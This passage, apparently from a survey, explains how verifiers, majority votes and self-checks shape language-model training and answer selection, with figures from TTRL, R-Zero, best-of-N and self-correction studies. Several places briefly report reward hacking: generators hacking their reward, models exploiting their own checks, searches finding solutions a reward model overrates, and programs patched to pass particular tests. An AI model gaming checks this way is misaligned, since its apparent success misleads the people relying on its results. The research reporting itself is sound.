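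Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python. They made two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver's majority vote supplies the label. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) writes it, the challenger's reward is

*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is 1 when half of them agree and 0.2 when 90% do. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on tests outside mathematics had risen by 3.81 points.

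This reward measures only how unsure the solver is. A badly worded question could split the vote just as a hard one could, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to problem generators hacking their reward. The labels also get worse as the questions get harder. According to VentureBeat's *Forget Data Labeling*, the share of correct labels, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Huang acknowledged this as a fundamental problem. New questions may also look different while exercising the same skills, according to *R-Diverse* (2026).

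Later methods often add back some outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger a few human examples, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, a method that draws questions and reference answers from documents.

| Method | Source of the questions | Source of the reward | Other outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | People | Agreement with the majority answer | A program that extracts answers |
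| Confidence rewards | People | The model's own token probabilities | None in the reward itself |
| Absolute Zero | The model | The output of Python programs | Task types and filters that people designed |
| R-Zero | The model | Agreement with the majority answer | A program that extracts answers and a penalty for repeated questions |

All four also start from a pretrained model.

### The sharpening argument

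He and colleagues, who include several of TTRL's creators, argue that rewards drawn from the model itself can only sharpen its first preferences. Their main proof concerns the majority vote. It uses a standard form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward minus a penalty for changing the model, where *β* is the weight of the penalty. If a share *p* of the model's attempts currently give the majority answer, the best possible update changes that share to

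*p*′ = *p* e^(1/*β*) / (*p* e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*)

One full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*). Suppose *β* is 1 and 40% of attempts give that answer. The first update raises the share to 64%, the second to 83%, the third to 93% and the fifth to 99%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most popular at the start.

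The formula does not depend on whether that answer is right. Sharpening makes single attempts much more accurate if the most popular answers are mostly correct, but it makes the model more consistent in its mistakes if they are mostly wrong. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that its share rises at every step. He and colleagues extend the argument to confidence rewards.

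To test whether sharpening happens in practice, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. On 22 problems, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct, but it increased the model's confidence in that answer. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Early gains, then collapse

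He and colleagues also trained the same model on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. For a while, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true answers on three tests. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because its attempts agreed more and more on wrong answers. They tuned four settings for each of the five rewards, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination. With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

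They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that better engineering would not prevent it, but one of their experiments suggests this is too strong. A small Qwen model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout its run, while a comparable base model fell to nearly zero by step 200. Among Llama models, the base version failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned one improved at first and collapsed later. Learning from traces first seems to delay collapse, perhaps for longer than these runs lasted.

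Dataset size also affects stability. In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model memorises answers to them without changing its general behaviour. They found that the model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. Another likely reason is that, with a small set, the model's attempts at each question come to agree. GRPO then gives those attempts an advantage of zero, so the question stops changing the model.

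The model was then trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, its majority answers to these problems were all still wrong, so it had settled on its mistakes. It still improved on AIME and on AMC, an easier American contest. This is strong evidence that training on one problem can help with another even when the label is wrong.

These findings suggest that TTRL is fairly safe because it trains on small tests. MATH-500 is near the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but Zuo and colleagues made only 10 passes through it, compared with about 37 in the run on 512 problems.

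The reward keeps rising, so a developer cannot use it to tell when to stop training before the collapse. He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a test, needing little compute, of whether a model is worth training with true answers. For seven models, it predicted the gains from such training well. Measuring collapse by their definition requires true answers, because they define it as the point where under 1% of rewards match those from the true answers, although they say the test needs no true labels.

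### Why wrong votes can cancel

One result from TTRL doesn't fit the sharpening argument. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500, with 64 attempts per problem, from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only made the model give its original majority answer to each question more often, majority-vote accuracy could not have risen.

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues offered an explanation. Two of the three researchers had helped create R-Zero. They argue that looking at one question at a time is a mistake, because each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless many other wrong labels push the model in the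 same direction.

As a toy example, suppose that the true labels for 100 questions each move the model one step east, and that 40 of the votes are wrong, each adding one step north or south. If the errors are unrelated, about half go north and half south. After 100 steps east, the model is then typically about six steps (the square root of 40) to one side, or about 4 degrees off course. If all 40 errors point north, it is 22 degrees off. With 10,000 questions and the same share of errors, unrelated errors would leave it less than half a degree off, but errors that all point north would still leave it 22 degrees off.

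In a real model, even the correct updates for different questions point in very different directions. For *B* updates of typical length *s*, with an average alignment of *ρ* between pairs, the total has a squared length of

*Bs*²(1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*)

Wilson and colleagues measured *ρ* for Qwen3-4B-Base. It was 0.022 for true-label updates on questions where the vote was right, and at most 0.0004 for the errors that voting introduced, about the same as for a random reward. Over 256 questions, an alignment of 0.022 makes the total update 2.6 times as long as it would be if the updates were unrelated. For the errors, the factor is at most 1.05. The direction that the true-label updates share might correspond to a general habit, such as finishing the working before answering.

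The researchers then compared whole majority-vote and true-label updates on five Qwen and Llama models, using the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Two true-label updates from different sets of questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because each set adds its own noise. After correction for this noise, the cosine between the majority-vote and true-label updates was 0.997 to 1.013, so their directions were indistinguishable (the correction can push an estimate slightly above 1). On 76 questions where the vote was wrong, the majority-vote update for the whole batch still made right answers more likely 82% of the time.

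A further test kept the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the cosine at 1.011. Flipping the same share by a common rule cut it to 0.287. The rule rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. When it flipped 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. This fits the earlier finding that random verifier errors do much less harm than a flaw the model can exploit everywhere. Confidence rewards also did worse than the vote in this comparison, because they favour the same kind of response on every question. On the two Llama models, the cosine for self-certainty was below 0.8 even after the researchers controlled for length.

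### What true labels still add

The two papers mostly describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted 26 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Updates can move the model in the right direction at first and still lead to collapse later, once the model's errors have changed.

True labels were already ahead within the short runs. After 20 steps, training on them had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on a single MATH-500 attempt by 26.2 points, compared with 23.7 for training on majority-vote labels. The gap was larger for the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts, which rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels but only to 77.2% with majority-vote labels. Majority-vote labels therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain on single attempts and about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. Most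 of their benefit was sharpening, as He and colleagues would expect.

Training did more than sharpen the model's existing answers, however. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, which it had not trained on, and right on 68. By step 20, 13 of the 66 wrong answers had become right, about three times as many as chance would produce, and only 3 of the 68 right answers had become wrong.

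Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain why training on true labels comes to outperform training on the model's votes. Doubling the batch size didn't clearly close the gap. Voting errors were slightly correlated from one step to the next, and over nine steps they added up a little faster than uncorrelated errors would. The votes also have to come from the current model. Labels based on the frozen base model's votes were nearly as accurate, but the resulting update contained only 63% of the true-label signal, compared with 98% for the current model's votes.

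Wilson and colleagues warn against returning to the same questions too often, because errors on them can build up. A result from He and colleagues supports this warning: on 32 wrongly labelled problems, the model became committed to wrong answers, though the damage did not spread to other problems. This is a concern for TTRL, which is meant to improve a model's answers to the same questions it trains on.

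Larger batches don't help when the same misconception affects many questions. A model that expands (*a* + *b*)² as *a*² + *b*² will make that mistake on hundreds of algebra questions. Its attempts will agree, so majority voting will reward the wrong answer, and each question will reinforce the same mistake. Wilson and colleagues took all their measurements in mathematics, where the models' mistakes were mostly unrelated. They expect voting to do worse in subjects where false beliefs are widespread. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that the field still has no formal framework for determining when such labels are reliable.

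Correcting a shared mistake generally requires a source that doesn't make it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check the answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward responses to which a model from a different family assigns high probability. A small Qwen model trained this way beat its original version in 70% of comparisons on open-ended requests, against 63% when it was trained on its own scores. A judging model with random weights still produced a 55.8% win rate, so not all of the gain came from the judge's knowledge. Both methods reintroduce an external verifier, though neither needs an answer key.

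### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking is much easier than solving. They returned to Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They trained two small Qwen base models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then answered a separate prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward.

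The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking. They then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. Both models ended up performing much better than versions trained with a low-entropy reward. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model did even better, rising from just over 60% to more than 80%.

The evidence is early and comes from one game with very simple checks. After the recovery, the accuracy of the verdicts settled somewhere above 50%, which is not high for a yes-or-no judgement. The smaller base model also learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested. DeepSeek had already applied the broader idea in DeepSeekMath-V2 to mathematical proofs, which are much harder to check than Countdown solutions.

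Self-checking can also be combined with voting. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own checks gave better labels than its votes mainly on questions where its attempts disagreed. The checks improved label accuracy by at most a little over 5 points, and added nothing where most attempts already agreed. The method therefore uses checks to choose the label only when agreement is low, and skips the question if no answer passes. It also rewards variety on questions where agreement is high, because plain TTRL made the model's solutions increasingly alike. Together these changes raised pass@1 by an average of 9.8 points over TTRL and pass@16 by 18.7.

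## What does a verifier add while a model is answering?

Unlike a verifier used in training, which changes the model, a verifier used while the model is answering affects only which answer the user gets. It can't help if every attempt is wrong, so its value depends on how often the model answers correctly and how well the verifier recognises a correct answer.

### Drawing many attempts

The simplest method, best-of-N, is to draw *N* attempts at a problem and keep one that the verifier accepts. If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, then by the pass@k formula given earlier, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that is right one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one right answer in 50 attempts. Researchers also call pass@k "coverage".

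Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, but only up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software repair tasks. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which used stronger models, solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for about $11, while one attempt per task with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

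However, the same tests both selected the successful attempts and scored them. The 56% is what a selector would achieve if it always agreed with the grader, and a programmer fixing a new bug rarely has such a selector. The tests were also imperfect graders. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, the tests could produce different results for the same program. In CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

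Coverage also grows more slowly than the formula suggests when problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data on MATH, a set of competition problems. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

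### Taking a vote

A majority vote needs no verifier, but it stops improving once the most common answer is clear. If 20% of a model's attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as they went from 100 attempts to 10,000. They also tried selecting an answer without the answer key, using a majority vote, a learned reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest gain in accuracy from any of these over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A better verifier would have had sound solutions to choose from, at least on easier problems. When the researchers read 105 GSM8K traces that had reached the right answer, they found that more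 than 90% were sound.

The gap between a majority vote and a perfect verifier is much smaller for a strong reasoning model. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, 86.7% with a majority vote, and 90.0% when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. The exam has 30 problems, so the vote got 26 right and a perfect verifier would have got 27. No verifier could have helped with the other three, because R1 never solved them. These results cover only one model on one short exam. On the same exam, OpenAI's o1 scored ten points higher when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts than it did with a majority vote.

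Voting helps most when a model often finds the right answer but makes scattered mistakes. A vote over 64 attempts raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces from 55.5% to 83.3%, but raised GPT-4o's only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Guo and colleagues explain that separate attempts don't build on each other, so a model that can't correct its mistakes within an attempt mostly repeats them.

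### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Real verifiers make mistakes, and extra attempts don't remove them. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. If the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right answer is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first part, *a*/*s*, is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second part is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Because *a*/*s* doesn't depend on *N*, it sets a ceiling on accuracy.

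If the model is right one time in ten, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, then *a* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.145. With ten attempts, the system submits a right answer 55% of the time, not far below the coverage of 65%. With 50 attempts, coverage is 99.5%, but the system submits a right answer only 69% of the time, and further attempts barely raise that rate. With the same verifier and a model that is right one time in a hundred, the ceiling is 17%.

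| Share of wrong answers accepted | Ceiling if *p* is 50% | Ceiling if *p* is 10% | Ceiling if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 25% | 80% | 31% | 4% |
| All | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The verifier in the bottom row accepts everything, so using it is the same as making a single attempt. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses such a verifier as its baseline. It also uses artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, to separate how well a method generates programs from how well it selects them. As the table shows, even a method whose verifier rejects 75% of wrong answers can reach only low accuracy on hard problems. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the verifier can accept only about one in 900 wrong answers for nine in ten accepted answers to be right.

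Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof but rejects half of the right ones, the ceiling is still 100%, and the system needs more attempts. But if the verifier also accepts some wrong answers, rejecting right ones does lower the ceiling. In the example above, rejecting half of the right answers would cut the ceiling from 69% to 53%. It also does harm when the system gets only one attempt. When Iyengar put a model-based verifier between a software agent and its users and allowed one attempt per task, the share of tasks solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

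### How much this matters in programming

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for real tests. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and graded them with much larger sets of tests. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

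Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For some of them, a program that passed was still less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. Brown and colleagues found that a weaker model with many attempts could beat a stronger one with a single attempt. The two results are compatible because that study used the same tests to select and grade programs, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a success.

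Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. If a right program earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and submitting nothing earns 0, submitting raises the expected score only when the accepted program has more than an 80% chance of being right. With this scoring, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they tested, even with no penalty for computation. Programs for the easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

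The figures may overstate the problem. Stroebl and colleagues count any program that fails the larger tests as wrong, but Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of such programs from MBPP that found only about half were wrong. The tasks are also short, and the models date from 2024. Newer models still face the ceiling, but stronger ones reach it on harder problems.

A verifier's error rate also depends on which model it is checking. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they had found that weaker models produce more false positives. The two papers measure false positives differently. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4o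 writes few wrong programs, so they can make up a small share of what passes even if nearly a third of them are accepted. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

Verifiers that work without reference answers also catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A developer who upgrades the model therefore has to test the verifier again.

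### Asking more judges, or stricter ones

Taking the majority verdict of several judging models adds little when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, and a majority of nine calls accepted 53.4%. Acceptance of right answers rose too, so the final success rate hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine calls instead of one improved results by as much as 4.8 points. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes.

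Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, so the developer must set a threshold for accepting an answer. With enough attempts, a system can be more accurate when the threshold is so strict that the verifier rejects nearly all the right answers. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time. A threshold that accepts half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones limits the system's accuracy to 9%. A stricter threshold that accepts 1% of the right answers and 0.01% of the wrong ones raises that limit to 50%, but the system then needs about 5,000 attempts for each answer it accepts.

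The ceiling therefore depends on how the verifier behaves at its strictest, and Gupta and Joshi note that tests with little computation can't predict this. A trial with a few hundred attempts would rarely include an error that occurs once in 10,000 wrong answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that exactly how far a method falls short of the best possible result depends on both the verifier's errors and how well the model covers the good answers.

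Taking the single highest-scoring answer is the extreme version of this approach, and it helps only if the highest-scoring answers are more often right. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing by a score that combined many verifiers got 86–93% right on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA the same method got about 43%, worse than one call to a judge.

### Searching step by step

Best-of-N completes every attempt, including those that go wrong in the first line. A process reward model can stop the failing attempts early. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) tested this on MATH with Google's PaLM 2. In its beam search, PaLM 2 might write 16 versions of the first step. The process reward model scores them, the search keeps the best four, and PaLM 2 writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete.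 The system then adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and submits the answer with the highest total.

Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human labels for reasoning steps. It was easy to exploit even with plain best-of-N, probably because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions, not PaLM 2's. They then replaced the human labels with automatic scores. PaLM 2 completed the solution several times from each step, and the step's score reflected how often it reached the right answer. Training the verifier still required reference answers.

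Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few attempts but often did worse with many. On easy problems, its accuracy fell as the search grew, because it found solutions that the process reward model overrated. Some of these ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. This resembles reward hacking in training, except that the search finds the reward model's flaws without changing the model that is answering. Beam search helped on problems of medium to high difficulty, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

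A more elaborate version looked up to three steps ahead before scoring each step. It generally did worse than the simpler methods for the same amount of computation, even though looking ahead should have made the scores more accurate. DeepSeek had trouble with a related method, Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero had used for board games. Guo and colleagues explain that text has far more possible continuations than a chess position. Limiting how far the search could branch left it stuck on mediocre solutions, and a model that could score partial solutions was hard to train. They still think tree search can improve answers when a scoring model already exists, but they couldn't use it to keep improving the answering model during training.

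The best method depends on a question's difficulty, so Snell and colleagues chose a method for each difficulty level. They nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, such as 16 attempts instead of 64. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per question and didn't count those attempts in the total computation, so the result shows how much computation a system could save if it knew the difficulty in advance.

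Later comparisons agree that no method is best everywhere. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) reached this conclusion in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* after generating 30 billion tokens with eight open models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a process reward model to guide its search, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when the search suited the problem.

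Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the model's and the verifier's error rates from a trial run, then uses them to decide how many attempts to draw, from which models, and how much checking to do. On new problems, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. But the trial run requires problems with known correct answers, so a developer who has no reliable way to check answers can't measure the verifier's error rate.

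### Revising until the tests pass

In a revision loop, the model writes an answer, a verifier reports what is wrong with it, and the model tries again. A programmer might run the model's program on a set of tests, give the failures to the model, and stop when every test passes. Later attempts can build on earlier ones, which voting and best-of-N don't allow.

Snell and colleagues tested revision without test results. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, to teach it to correct earlier attempts. Its accuracy rose gradually over a long series of revisions, but it turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the last answer was not always the best. Using a verifier or a vote to choose among the revisions gave slightly better results than the same number of separate attempts. Revision alone worked best on easy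 problems, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts for the best results.

A system can use passing tests to decide when to stop, but they don't remove the ceiling. Iyengar's formula also applies to a system that stops at the first accepted attempt, which may be a false positive. Feedback can raise the ceiling by making right answers more common, but it can also lower the ceiling if the model uses the reported failures to patch a program for those particular tests without fixing the underlying fault.

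ARC puzzles suit revision because a system can test a proposed rule on the worked examples. Chollet and colleagues describe two entrants, Berman and Pang, whose systems propose many rules, check them against the examples and refine the best. Berman's system writes its rules in ordinary language, and Pang's writes them in Python. A rule may fit every example and still fail on the new grid.

Poetiq built a revision loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro without retraining the model. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the loop raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, the system uses feedback on each proposed solution to revise it, and determines on its own when to stop. TechTalks also reports that the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average, which is hard to reconcile with a cost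 38 times higher. That average may count whole runs of the loop, not single calls to the model.

The gain is large, but ARC Prize's post doesn't show how much of it came from the feedback alone, because it gives no score for spending the same $31 on separate attempts and a vote among their answers. Chollet and colleagues add that current loops are domain-specific and that a general one would still need a source of feedback.

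### High-effort modes

Commercial models often have a mode that uses more computation on each answer, and it isn't always clear whether a verifier is involved. DeepSeek's account of R1 is among the clearer ones. R1's single-attempt scores come from one long trace, and voting is added separately. R1 also shows that a model can use more computation without selecting among attempts. On a collection of 2024 competition problems, Guo and colleagues found that it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

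OpenAI used a scoring function for o1 on AIME and a selection procedure for the programming contest. Both were set up for those particular tests, so they don't establish how OpenAI's products work. Outsiders had to guess how o3-preview worked.

The evidence about Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's high-effort mode, is also indirect. By ARC Prize's count, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens to solve one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96. ARC Prize interprets the longer reasoning as room for more exploration and checking. But the total could come from one long trace, or from many shorter ones with a vote or a separate verifier choosing among them, so the token count can't show whether Deep Think uses a verifier.

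Deep Think scored 45% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $77 per task, according to TechTalks, so Poetiq's loop was cheaper and more accurate. Poetiq also published its code, so outsiders can inspect how the loop uses feedback. Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build similar loops into their commercial services. A customer who sees only the final answer then couldn't tell whether the model produced it in one attempt or a verifier picked it from many attempts.

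## Can a model check its own work without outside help?

Revision improves an answer only if something identifies its errors. A model that could judge its own answers would need no external verifier for this, but experiments in 2023 and 2024 suggested that language models could not. Since then, developers have trained models to test their own programs and criticise their own proofs, with much better results. In 2026, AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics, though people and proof checkers still do much of the checking.

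### Asking a model to try again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models that had only the question and their own answer to work from. They prompted each model to answer a question, then to review its answer for mistakes, then to answer again with the review attached. On 200 problems from GSM8K, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice questions about everyday life that STaR also used. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to look for mistakes pushed it towards them.

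Earlier papers had reported that self-correction helped. Huang and colleagues found that two of the methods had used the reference answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. This is not very impressive, because the test is multiple-choice and a model that is told when it is wrong can find the right answer by elimination. In a third method, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

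These models gained nothing from reviewing their own work, but how much the review hurt depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt simply told GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of only one problem out of 200.

Models may also be better at correcting themselves partway through an answer than after finishing one. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models, including some with no special training on long traces, corrected the errors in the same response. A planted error may be easier for a model to notice than its own, since the model would probably not have written it. Still, the result suggests that models already had some ability to correct themselves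 that reinforcement learning could build on.

### Puzzles with a perfect checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, thought that tests like GSM8K were too easy and multiple-choice questions too forgiving. They chose four tasks for which a program can check any answer without error (a sound verifier). In Game of 24, a close relative of Countdown, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours each point in a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player finds a series of moves that rearranges some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and objects renamed, so that one of the moves is "succumb".

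GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again with its own criticism attached, until it accepted an answer or ran out of rounds. In other runs, the sound verifier judged the answers. Each score covers 100 puzzles.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Sound verifier reports the first error | Sound verifier picks from 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
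| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded good answers and often ended on a worse one. It also accepted 25 of 382 wrong colourings. In the earlier formula, this gives a *J* of about −0.02, so its verdicts carried no useful information. They were right 72.4% of the time only because most of the colourings were wrong. Rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time.

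Blocksworld is an exception to the paper's general finding. GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans there, and checking its own plans raised its score by 15 points. Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the verifier is sound. The results on three of the tasks fit that conclusion, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 scored 60% when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when the verifier identified the first error.

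### Kambhampati's proposal

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving the checking to other programs. In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model suggests a plan and a set of external critics tests it, each for a different kind of fault. The system sends their objections back to the model, which suggests new plans until one passes. However unreliable the model is, any plan that passes is correct in every respect that the critics test soundly. Whether any plan passes still depends on the model's ability to come up with a suitable one. The model can also help write the task description that the critics use, which covers details such as what must be true before each action. People then correct the description.

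They expect self-checking to fail because a language model spends a fixed amount of time on each token, however hard the question is. They infer that it can't be reasoning in a principled way and is more likely retrieving something similar from its training text. If so, checking isn't easier for the model just because it takes fewer steps than solving, since the model isn't carrying out the steps. This argument is weaker for reasoning models, which can write a longer trace when a check is harder.

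Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect relevant criticism from a model unless its training had included "corrections data" as well as correct data. Developers have since trained models on such corrections.

Kambhampati also offered an explanation for the optimism about self-checking. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he pointed out that many of the positive claims came from tasks such as essay writing, which have no sound verifier. On such tasks, people can easily mistake a poor critic for a good one because they have no reliable way to test it.

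### When checking is easier than solving

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a right answer and recognising one. The standard example is 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether each variable in a set can be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion possible combinations, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the list.

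Checking an answer is much easier than finding one for some problems, but not for others. Proofs usually take much less effort to read than to find, although a careful reader can still miss a subtle error. A model can check a proposed solution to a list of constraints by testing it against each one, but nobody knows a comparably short check that works in general for the claim that no solution exists. To check a long sum, a model more or less has to do the sum again. A model that misremembers the date of a treaty will probably also accept the wrong date when it reviews its answer.

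Even when a problem is easier to check than to solve, a model may not be good at checking its own answers. Self-checking helps a model choose among its answers only if the ones it accepts are right more often than its answers overall, which happens exactly when *J* is above zero. A short program can check both graph colourings and block plans perfectly, but GPT-4's *J* was −0.02 for graph colourings and 0.66 for block plans.

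The gap also varies by question. Li and colleagues found that checking had almost no advantage over voting on questions where a model's attempts agreed moderately, because the model was about as unsure when checking as when solving.

### How o3 came to test its own programs

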